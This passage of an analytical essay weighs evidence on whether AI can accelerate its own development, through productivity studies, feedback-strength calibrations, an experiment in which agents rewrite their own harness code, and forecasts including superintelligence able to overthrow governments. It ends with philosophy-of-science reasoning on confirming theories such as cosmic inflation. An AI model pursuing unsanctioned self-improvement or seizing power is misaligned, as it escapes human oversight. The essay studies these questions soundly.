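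Controlled trials would be better evidence, but there are few. In early 2025, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks, and the AI tools slowed them down. Today's tools are much better, so that result is out of date. METR then ran a larger trial with 57 developers but, according to Tadepalli, warned that the developers had been selective about which tasks to submit and had reported their times unreliably.

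Code output is easier to count but is a less direct measure of research progress. AI tools may write longer programs than people would, and a laboratory that produces eight times as much code does not necessarily have eight times as many good ideas. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in a share of its research computing is also less informative than it looks, because a share that grew a hundredfold must have started at 1 per cent or less. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, nine-tenths of the company's research computing still went to other things.

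Google DeepMind's finding comes closest to measuring overall progress. It found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

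The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug later systems, so his statement supports the feedback claim, but it is also compatible with a steady trend. If AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress would continue at its old pace instead of slowing.

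Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Companies were also using far more computing power and hiring many more researchers, which could explain the change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI development as a series of cycles and concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback. Large budgets can produce fast progress while the feedback is weak, and a loop that has just become strong enough to sustain itself may look like ordinary progress at first.

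### A return of 9 per cent against a threshold of 15

Cunningham and colleagues separate the feedback from everything else by asking how much more research gets done when AI systems become slightly more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

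The calculation starts with how much research it has taken to improve algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. So in the past, research effort had to triple for efficiency to triple.

The next step is from efficiency to capability. Across models, tripling the training compute adds about 7.1 points to the index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling efficiency does the same. For progress to keep its pace without outside help, those 7.1 points have to triple research effort, which then pays for the next tripling of efficiency. Each point must therefore contribute

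ln 3 / 7.1 = 0.15

or about 15 per cent. If each point contributes more than that, progress accelerates.

To estimate the actual return, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. The score rose by 16 points between the two models, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That gives

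ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. At this rate, tripling efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3, so the feedback has about 0.56 of the strength it needs. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make researchers about twelve times as productive.

This is a very rough estimate, as Cunningham and colleagues emphasise. The fourfold figure comes from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth per year for all the methods that go into a model. The table shows the strength of the feedback, recalculated for three productivity gains at both growth rates, against the threshold of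 1.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination is above the threshold, and it relies on a self-reported figure that is probably too high. It also assumes that research inputs only tripled each year, which may be too low for 2026 given how quickly OpenAI's use of AI coding tools grew. Still, a plausible change to a single input can reverse the conclusion.

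The 9 per cent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. A survey taken once cannot rule out that the return on recent points is already above the threshold. If the first eight points made staff only 10 per cent more productive and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the return on recent points would be about 16 per cent, just above the threshold.

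Spending provides another check. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the return per point should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how well improvements in AI make up for running fewer copies of it. Older studies put that number at 0.15 to 0.3. A return of 15 per cent would then require companies to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the actual share. It is probably still small, which would put the current return well below 9 per cent.

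### Point estimates above the threshold

Tadepalli's October 2026 calibration gives a more favourable result for the acceleration claim. It estimates two returns, one for efficiency and one for capability. In his model, progress accelerates only if both are above 1.

The efficiency return is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates it by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff at leading laboratories:

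0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both growth rates are logarithmic. They correspond to efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold.

The capability return measures how quickly AI takes over tasks that only humans could do before. There is no public list of AI research tasks to calculate it from. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but it published only totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the capability return from METR's time horizon. If AI can do tasks that take people up to a certain time, and researchers know how working hours are split between short and long tasks, they can work out what share of the work AI can do.

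Based on METR's data, each doubling of the time horizon appears to automate about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to computing power, which the acceleration claim assumes is fixed. Under a standard assumption about how well work on one task can replace work on another, the capability return is 3.45.

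Both point estimates are above 1, but the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, only the capability return was above 1. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose.

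The capability estimate is less secure than its large value suggests. Its breakdown of working hours among long tasks is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. METR also notes that its tasks differ from real work because they have a clearly defined scope and a program can score them. If AI research contains many open-ended tasks, a longer time horizon may automate much less of it than Tadepalli calculates. Still, no single input within his range brings the capability return below 1, though several pessimistic inputs together do.

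The picture is less clear-cut for efficiency, and Tadepalli finds that learning its true growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. Learning the exact growth rate of the time horizon, which gets far more public attention, would remove almost none of it.

His figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among a study of training efficiency in language models, a similar study in image recognition, and an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach's team retrained old models with and without individual improvements and found that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 appeared only in large training runs. The part that did not depend on size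 grew by only about 9 per cent a year. The efficiency return would be 1.26 without this last estimate and 0.10 if it were the only one used.

The choice between these figures matters because efficiency gains that need ever larger training runs would stall if computing power stopped growing. The best reply, in an appendix by Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found improvements for large training runs because companies were putting their money there. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for improvements that work on smaller runs. Nobody has tested whether they would find as many.

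Before these papers, the main estimate came from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought on whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli lists their range for the efficiency return as 1 to 4, so his own estimate is close to the bottom of theirs. They assumed that AI had already automated all AI research, and they used training efficiency, while his main measure is the cost of running a trained model. The other central estimates he lists range from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models.

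### Why the two calibrations disagree

The two calibrations compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of research inputs and get almost the same ratio, although their conclusions differ more.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency per year | 3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Growth of research inputs per year | 3-fold (staff and computing power) | 2.4-fold (staff) |
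| Efficiency growth divided by input growth | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Extra research from 1 per cent more efficiency | 0.56 per cent | 1 per cent, eventually |
| Strength of the feedback (threshold 1) | 0.56 | 1.07 |

Tadepalli and Cunningham's group disagree mainly about how much an efficiency gain increases research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this from what engineers report today, when people still do much of the work. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems eventually do nearly all of the work, so 1 per cent more efficiency means 1 per cent more research.

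The results are therefore compatible, since the feedback could be too weak to sustain acceleration now and become strong enough once AI does most of the research. Tadepalli's estimate assumes that current trends continue until then. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate does not depend on this assumption, but it cannot be used to predict the later period because the return per point is changing.

The other important difference is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges leaving out of the model. His sources suggest that computing makes up about two-thirds of research spending and that this spending grows 3.7-fold a year. If experimental computing power counts as a research input, inputs grow faster and the efficiency return falls to 0.92 / 1.15 = 0.80.

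The return falls further if the supply of chips is fixed. Suppose each input contributes to research in proportion to its share of spending. Adding AI researchers then increases only the one-third that comes from labour, and the return is about 0.27. This figure may be too low, because better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Even so, an estimate of 1.07 applies only if AI researchers can run enough experiments.

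The evidence on that point is contradictory. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whose study both papers use, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute labour for computing power. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means substitution is easy. When they counted only experiments close in size to the largest models, it was −0.10, which in practice means that extra researchers cannot make up for missing experiments at all.

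Even a return slightly above 1 would provide little support for the explosion claim. Burtsev's model has a similar threshold and also includes the generation time that Ord emphasises. However fast research becomes, an extra gain can grow through feedback by at most ln R / τ per year, where R is the strength of the feedback and τ is the generation time in years. With R = 1.07 and a generation time of six months, a gain takes at least five years to double through feedback. With the same generation time and R = 2.21, the top of Tadepalli's interval for the lower of his two returns, it could double in about five months. Progress might be fast in both cases for other reasons, but only the larger value would make the feedback itself explosive on the timescale that the claim requires.

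### The ignition test

All of these estimates of the feedback's strength are based on historical trends. A more direct test would be to let an AI system improve itself and then check whether the improved version is better at making further improvements.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI came closest to doing this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system has two loops. In the inner loop, an AI agent tries to improve code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's own code, tests the new version on a set of AI research tasks and keeps it if it does better. Every version has the same budget, so a higher score has to come from a better method. The agents could change only the "harness", which is the code that controls how an agent searches, what it remembers and how it checks its work.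 They could not change the underlying language models.

In an eight-day run without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including one in weather forecasting, so its improvement was not limited to the original tasks.

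This is good evidence for the feedback claim, but only the inner agent improved during the run. The outer agent, which proposed the rewrites, was the engineers' agent throughout. A system can keep producing better agents without becoming better at producing them. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) emphasise this distinction in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore added what they call the ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps, which appeared at step 47, and made it the outer agent. For comparison, they also tested the engineers' agent in that role. Each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same starting agent.

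The self-improved agent and the engineers' agent had almost identical average final scores, 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, while the engineers' agent took about 40. If that difference is real, it matters more than the final scores, because the acceleration claim is about speed and both agents may have been approaching the best score any harness could reach. But each average covers only three runs, so one lucky run can easily shift it. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and claim only that the self-improved agent was not obviously worse.

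The main problem is that the inner agent's results vary from run to run, so the outer agent sometimes keeps a rewrite that did well by chance and then builds on it. Srikanth and colleagues write that a definitive comparison would need more runs, with each final agent tested on separate benchmarks, and that this would cost too much.

Suppose the final scores of identical agents typically differ from their average by 0.01. By a rough calculation, Weco would then need about 16 runs of each agent, instead of three, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 between two agents. At the pace of the original eight-day run, doing those 32 runs one after another would take more than four months.

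A clear win would still establish only one step. In Chalmers's series of shrinking gains, every machine designs a better one, yet capability levels off. A decisive test would promote the winner to the outer loop, let it produce a successor, and repeat this for several generations with the same budget each time. If improvement accelerates, each generation should need less time than the last for a comparable gain. The agents would also need to be able to change how the underlying models are trained, because a harness can only make better use of an existing model.

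An experiment by METR gives a reason to expect diminishing returns within a generation of models. In July 2026 METR compared how much AI agents and human experts could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for a given amount of money. The experts cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' first improvements were much cheaper, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take the agents' results, which come from a single run, as a sign that spending more on current agents quickly stops helping. METR would have to repeat the test with newer models to learn whether they stall at a different point.

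### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Cunningham and colleagues propose several other experiments, most of which only AI companies could run. To learn whether the need to run experiments limits research progress, a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Since this is expensive, they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour.

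An even simpler method would be for a company to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If a typical manager answered 1.1 times for researchers alone and 2 times for both, that would suggest that a large increase in AI labour would achieve little without more chips. These would only be opinions, but they would come from people who make decisions about staff and computing power every week.

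Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial to measure the return on capability, which is how much researchers gain from extra capability. A company could, for example, randomly give some of its researchers its newest model and others the previous one. This would measure the gain from one step in capability, whereas existing surveys cover the gain from using AI at all. Repeating the trial with every new model would show whether the return is approaching 15 per cent.

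Companies could provide some of the most useful measurements without running an experiment. They could publish how much computing power they used to train recent models, which outsiders have had to guess since 2024, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. They could also measure algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of training run, to find out how much of it would remain if the runs stopped growing. Much of Tadepalli's uncertainty comes from the growth of efficiency, so these efficiency measurements could change his estimate more than any new benchmark.

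Measurements inside one company could still miss a feedback loop that spans the industry. Burtsev shows that feedback too weak to sustain itself within any one company can sustain itself across an industry, because each company's improvements also help its competitors. This resembles the earlier example, in which software and chips could accelerate together.

### Evidence that both views can absorb

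Better data may not end the dispute. The Georgetown workshop found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence. Toner and colleagues trace this to the two groups' different assumptions about how AI research works.

elsiejang1 quotes an example from their report. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that AI models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects fast progress could reply that the models only lack good software for the purpose, and will catch up when they get it. elsiejang1 connects this with the Duhem–Quine thesis, a principle in the philosophy of science. It holds that no hypothesis can be tested alone, because every prediction also depends on background assumptions, and a failed prediction does not reveal which of them was wrong. Le Verrier had the same difficulty with Uranus and Mercury.

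But an excuse usually implies a prediction. If poor software is holding models back, their performance should improve soon after they get better software. If it doesn't, a person who still expects fast progress needs another excuse, and each additional excuse makes that view less probable. Toner and colleagues likewise think better indicators would be valuable even though people will disagree about what they mean. Their suggestions include performance on long and messy tasks, how companies divide their research spending, and the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release.

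The most important evidence against the fast view would be a return per index point that stayed near 9 per cent, or fell, over several generations of models while AI took over more of the research, because people who expect an acceleration could no longer explain the low return by saying that humans still do most of the work. The fast view would also lose support if AI agents kept stalling after a few thousand dollars of spending in tests like METR's, however capable the underlying models became, or if a larger ignition test found that later generations needed as much time as earlier ones to make the same gain.

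The slow view would be much less plausible if algorithmic efficiency grew faster each year while a company's staff and computing power barely increased. Sceptics could attribute one such year to luck or to ideas borrowed from competitors, but they could hardly explain three in a row across the whole industry that way. Success at open-ended work would also count against the slow view, because sceptics often expect AI to stop improving there. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues. If reviewers began to accept such papers regularly, without knowing who had written them, sceptics could no longer argue that AI succeeds only where a program can check the answer.

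## Combining the arguments into a credence

Until there is better evidence, anyone assigning a credence to an intelligence explosion has to combine incomplete measurements with arguments that are weak on their own. Dawid explains how his three arguments could be stronger together than separately.

### How the three arguments support one another

Dawid thinks each argument has a weakness that another can make up for. Scientists may fail to find alternatives because the problem is too hard for them. A field's past successes are weak evidence about a new theory unless it resembles the theories that succeeded. And a theory may solve unexpected problems only because the problems are connected at a deeper level, in which case its rivals might solve them too.

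The track record can strengthen the no-alternatives argument, which is open to the objection that scientists may lack the ability to find the alternatives. If they often missed good alternatives, many of the theories they did find would have failed their tests, so limited ability can't explain a long run of successful predictions. The no-alternatives argument in turn narrows the comparison class to earlier theories that also had no known rivals. Dawid thinks string theory also needs unexpected coherence, because it is so much harder than its predecessors. He takes such coherence as a sign that physicists understand the subject well enough for the comparison to hold.

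The earlier worked example shows how strong this repair can be. A theory has either no alternatives (probability 0.3) or five (0.7), and it is viable with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. Suppose scientists would always miss all five alternatives. A failed search then provides no evidence for the theory, and the credence in it stays at 0.39.

Now suppose physicists have tested four earlier theories without known rivals, and three passed. To keep the example simple, assume the new theory has as many alternatives as each of those four. The probability of three passes out of four is 0.29 if there are no alternatives and 0.016 if there are five. The credence that there are no alternatives rises from 0.3 to 0.88, and the credence in the new theory from 0.39 to 0.82.

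### When a premise fails or the arguments share an error

The repair works only if the new theory really is like the earlier ones. If there is a 0.25 chance that it is, and the record is otherwise irrelevant, the credence is

0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.39 = 0.50

Discovering an alternative lowers the credence more. In this example, a theory with one known alternative has five alternatives in all, so the credence falls to 0.17 however good the field's record is. The record had raised the credence only by making it more likely that the theory had no alternatives.

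Dawid considers it an advantage that all three arguments rely on the same hypothesis, Y, that few theories could account for the data. But the arguments may share a mistake, because the same experts usually decide which rivals are serious, which problems a theory has solved and which earlier theories it resembles. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that every wave needs a medium, so they overlooked alternatives to the aether and saw sound and water waves as the right precedents for light.

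Suppose a physicist starts with a credence of 0.1 in a theory and then makes three favourable observations, one for each argument. Each observation has a probability of 0.9 if the theory is viable and 0.3 if it isn't. If the observations are independent, the physicist's credence rises to 0.75. But if there is a 0.1 chance that the experts share a bias that would produce all three observations whether or not the theory is viable, it rises only to 0.40.

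Adding more arguments of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. With six such observations instead of three, the credence would be 0.99 if they were independent, but 0.39 if we allow for the possible bias. Beyond a certain point, further agreement is stronger evidence for the bias than for the theory.

### Cosmic inflation

Cosmologists have some evidence for cosmic inflation but not enough to establish that it happened. Around 1980, Alan Guth was working out what grand unified theories implied for the early universe, and Alexei Starobinsky was studying quantum corrections to general relativity. Both found that space would have gone through a brief period of exponential expansion.

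Guth soon realised that inflation would also solve two puzzles he had not been working on. The oldest light in the universe has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000, although in the standard big bang model most of the regions it comes from had never been in contact. If inflation happened, those regions were once close together. Space is also almost perfectly flat, which in the standard model requires a very precise density at the start. Inflation would have flattened space from almost any starting point.

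Physicists then found that inflation could explain where galaxies came from. It would have stretched tiny quantum fluctuations into slight differences in density, which later grew into galaxies. Physicists predicted the statistical pattern of these differences long before satellites measured it.

In his 2023 assessment, Wolf calls this a particularly strong case of unexpected coherence. The flatness and the density pattern are part of that coherence, but they are also ordinary evidence because inflation successfully predicted them. Anyone adding up the case for inflation should therefore count them only once.

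Wolf thinks it is too early for a no-alternatives argument for inflation. Bouncing cosmologies, in which the universe contracted before it began to expand, can account for the same observations. Many of them need complications, such as an extra field or changes to the theory of gravity, to remain stable or to match the density pattern. But inflation has difficulties too, and some physicists argue that only a tiny fraction of the universe's possible starting states would have led to it.

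Wolf also rejects the track-record argument that Dawid and McCoy make for inflation. They point out that physicists have succeeded before with fields like the one that would drive inflation, and that cosmologists have successfully applied general relativity at scales far beyond those where anyone had tested it. Wolf replies that the big bang model without inflation, unlike the Standard Model without the Higgs mechanism, fits the observations if the universe started in the right state. That state looks improbable, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to calculate how improbable it is.

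Wolf concludes that there is not yet a compelling case for significant meta-empirical confirmation of inflation, because two of the three arguments are weak. Inflation's explanatory successes cannot make up for those two. The successes are supposed to show that few theories are possible, but bouncing models can explain the same facts.

The data have not settled the question either. Inflation should have produced gravitational waves, but the Planck satellite found no sign of them, and its measurements imply that any such waves are less than a tenth as strong as the density differences. This counts against many of the simplest versions of inflation, but many of the 74 single-field versions listed in one survey still fit the data. Bouncing models generally predict very weak waves.

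Suppose a cosmologist has a credence of 0.7 in inflation and 0.3 in a bounce, and thinks the probability that Planck would find no primordial gravitational waves is 0.5 if inflation happened and 0.9 if a bounce did. When Planck finds none, the cosmologist's credence in inflation falls to 0.56. Wolf thinks inflation could become nearly as necessary to cosmology as the Higgs mechanism was to particle physics if astronomers detected waves with the right properties.

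### An illustrative calculation for AI

The self-improvement argument has less meta-empirical support than cosmic inflation. Its best unplanned success is a loose fit with economic history, its acceleration and explosion claims have known alternatives, and nobody has tested a prediction about what happens once AI takes over AI research. None of the three meta-empirical arguments is strong enough to make up for the weakness of the others, so a credence has to come mostly from the measurements and from judgements about the mechanism.

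The explosion claim includes the acceleration claim, which in turn includes the feedback claim. Its probability is therefore a product:

P(explosion) = P(feedback) × P(acceleration given feedback) × P(explosion given acceleration)

The table applies this formula to three imaginary observers, using numbers invented to show how the calculation works. Each observer is consistently optimistic or pessimistic, like the physicists in the supersymmetry model by Dawid and Wells.

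| Observer | Feedback | Acceleration, given feedback | Explosion, given acceleration | Explosion claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Middle observer | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Sceptic | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The optimist's final credence is about 25 times the sceptic's. They differ by a factor of 1.1 on feedback, 4.7 on acceleration and 5 on explosion, so almost all of the disagreement comes from the last two, in nearly equal parts.

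Better measurements of acceleration would remove only some of the disagreement. If they brought everyone to a credence of 0.4 in acceleration, the optimist would still have a credence of 0.20 in the explosion claim and the sceptic 0.04. The remaining disagreement is about how far and how fast an acceleration would go, which nobody has been able to measure.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. Someone might doubt the acceleration claim because they think AI systems lack the judgement to direct research. When they estimate the last factor, they should assume that progress is accelerating, which would mean that this obstacle was smaller than they thought. If they apply the same doubt again at full strength, their final credence will be too low.

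New evidence can change one factor and leave the others alone. Suppose the middle observer takes into account Google DeepMind's finding of no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The observer thinks such a finding had a probability of 0.5 if the acceleration claim is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. The credence in acceleration becomes

0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32

and the credence in the explosion claim falls from 0.11 to 0.09.

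In November 2026, after three months inside Anthropic, METR published evidence that supports the acceleration claim. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that METR concluded Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. If the observer gives this finding a probability of 0.7 given that the acceleration claim is right and 0.5 given that it is wrong, the credence rises back to 0.4.

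Neither finding changes the observer's credence much, because each is compatible with both views. AI could double the pace of research once without making it keep speeding up, and a company might see no speed-up because its AI systems are not yet good enough. The two 2026 calibrations of the feedback don't settle the matter either, because they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Why a better formula may add little

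As in the supersymmetry model, the chance of an alternative no one has thought of limits how much credence even a perfect fit to the data can add.

Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.4 to a growth equation with r above 1, 0.5 to its known rivals, and 0.1 to an alternative that nobody has thought of. In that alternative, progress eventually slows, but until then it looks the same. The equation turns out to match new data that the known rivals had only a 0.01 chance of matching. The credence in the equation rises to

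0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1) = 0.79

If the known rivals had only a 0.0001 chance of matching the data, the fit would be a hundred times stronger evidence against them, but the credence would rise only to 0.80. It cannot go above 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, because the data cannot count against an unconceived alternative that fits them equally well. Someone who started with 0.3 for the unconceived alternative and 0.3 for the known rivals could not get above 0.57.

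Proving that the equation leads to an asymptote when r is above 1 does not show that AI research follows the equation. Raising the limit on credence requires evidence that unconceived alternatives are unlikely, such as a thorough search by independent groups or a series of similar models that made correct predictions. Dawid's arguments are meant to supply such evidence, but they supply little of it for AI.

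### What AI researchers said in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what they expected. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

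Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen doubted that growth would be explosive because of technical constraints, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. The constraint they cited most often was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

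None of these figures is a credence. Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the risk urgent, but someone can consider a risk urgent while giving it a one in ten chance. Many worried that automated research would speed up other dangers or outpace regulators, which could happen without an explosion. Field and colleagues also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth and set no time limit. Exponential growth corresponds to r = 1 in the growth equation, so it falls short of the acceleration claim.

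The sample was not random either. Ten of the participants came through professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations, and most of the rest had published or presented work on related topics. The interviews also took place before the rapid progress of 2026.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One researcher who had left such a company explained that people inside had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. But interviewees also said that strong believers tend to join these companies, and that academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. Participants said their colleagues tended to think as they did, so agreement among seven company researchers is weaker evidence than agreement among seven people who formed their views independently.

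### Forecasts from November 2026

Several forecasters gave probabilities in November 2026, but for different events. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gives the group's new forecasts. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an estimate by Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

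| Forecaster | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 0.1 to 0.2 | A "software-only singularity" within three years |
| Erdil | About 0.2 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | Above 0.5 | The same event before 2029 |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down |
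| Lifland and colleagues | "Likely" | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team, in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | No number | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |

Erdil's software-only singularity comes closest to the explosion claim. He describes a feedback loop that runs on a fixed pool of computing power, continues through many orders of magnitude, and produces something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high credence in it.

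Erdil's estimate is for an explosion within three years, however, while the middle observer's 0.11 has no deadline. An explosion could also come later, so Erdil's credence that one will ever happen must be at least as high as his estimate. Although he was the more sceptical guest, he is therefore probably closer to the optimist than the middle observer is. For Kokotajlo to get above 0.5, even with the optimist's 0.98 for feedback, the product of the other two factors would have to be above 0.51, which would be true if each were 0.72.

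Erdil also gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, which means he sees a 0.5 chance of it coming before then. This is compatible with a 0.2 chance of an explosion before 2029, since the other 0.3 can fall between 2029 and 2040.

Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody slows AI development down. If there were a 0.3 chance of a slowdown that prevented the outcome, Christiano's estimate of one in three would fall to about 0.23 overall. The AI Futures Project's forecast is for full automation, which could happen without any acceleration afterwards.

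Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he thought AI was a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected that automating their work would compress so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has done best on well-defined problems and has shown little ability to ask deep questions or invent new fields. But he argues this matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that work rather than new theories. Much of the progress could then come from persistence and combining known ideas, both of which current systems are good at.

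This strengthens the earlier reply that much of AI research is checkable, but it answers the bottleneck argument less convincingly. A computer can check a mathematical proof with little computation, but researchers may need a large, expensive training run to learn whether a new method works at scale. Patel's position is also narrower than his forecast might suggest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, and says that current models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive.

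The forecasts also share some evidence. Patel cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, and so do Lifland and colleagues. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and its estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration was a guess. If METR's figures are too high, both forecasts lose support.

### Accepting a claim and pursuing it

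Wolf calls cosmic inflation's explanatory successes a very compelling reason to pursue the theory, but doubts that they confirm it. Accepting a theory means treating it as well enough supported to rely on, while pursuing it means judging that it deserves more time and money. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (2023), which Wolf wrote with the philosopher Patrick Duerr, applies this distinction to inflation and treats virtues such as explanatory power as signs of promise.

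Wolf also sympathises with the philosopher Frank Cabrera's proposal to treat all of Dawid's arguments as reasons to pursue a theory. Dawid disagrees. He thinks that reasons to work on a theory regardless of its viability often conflict, and persuade only when all the candidates are about equally promising. He considers a theory's likely viability the strongest reason to work on it. He adds that knowing how probable a theory is has value in itself in fundamental physics, whereas medical researchers, who want a cure, may only need to know whether an approach is worth trying.

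Preparing for an intelligence explosion is more like medicine in this respect, because people need to know whether a precaution is worth its cost. If a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss of b in an explosion, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of an explosion is greater than c/b. All three imaginary observers should support a precaution that costs 0.5 per cent of the loss it would prevent. If it costs 5 per cent, the sceptic should oppose it, and if it costs 20 per cent, only the optimist should support it.

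Erdil and Kokotajlo's debate followed this pattern. They agreed that society needs a plan whichever of their estimates is right, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, which would require much greater sacrifices than planning. Similarly, at least 11 of the 25 researchers interviewed must have been sceptical about explosive growth while considering automated AI research an urgent risk, since 16 held the first view and 20 held the second.

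Testing a claim is different, because a test is most useful to people whose decisions could change with the result. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in the acceleration claim would probably act the same way after one more experiment. The middle observer, at 0.4, has much more to learn from a larger ignition test or a randomised trial inside an AI company, and could reasonably help pay for one without accepting the claim.
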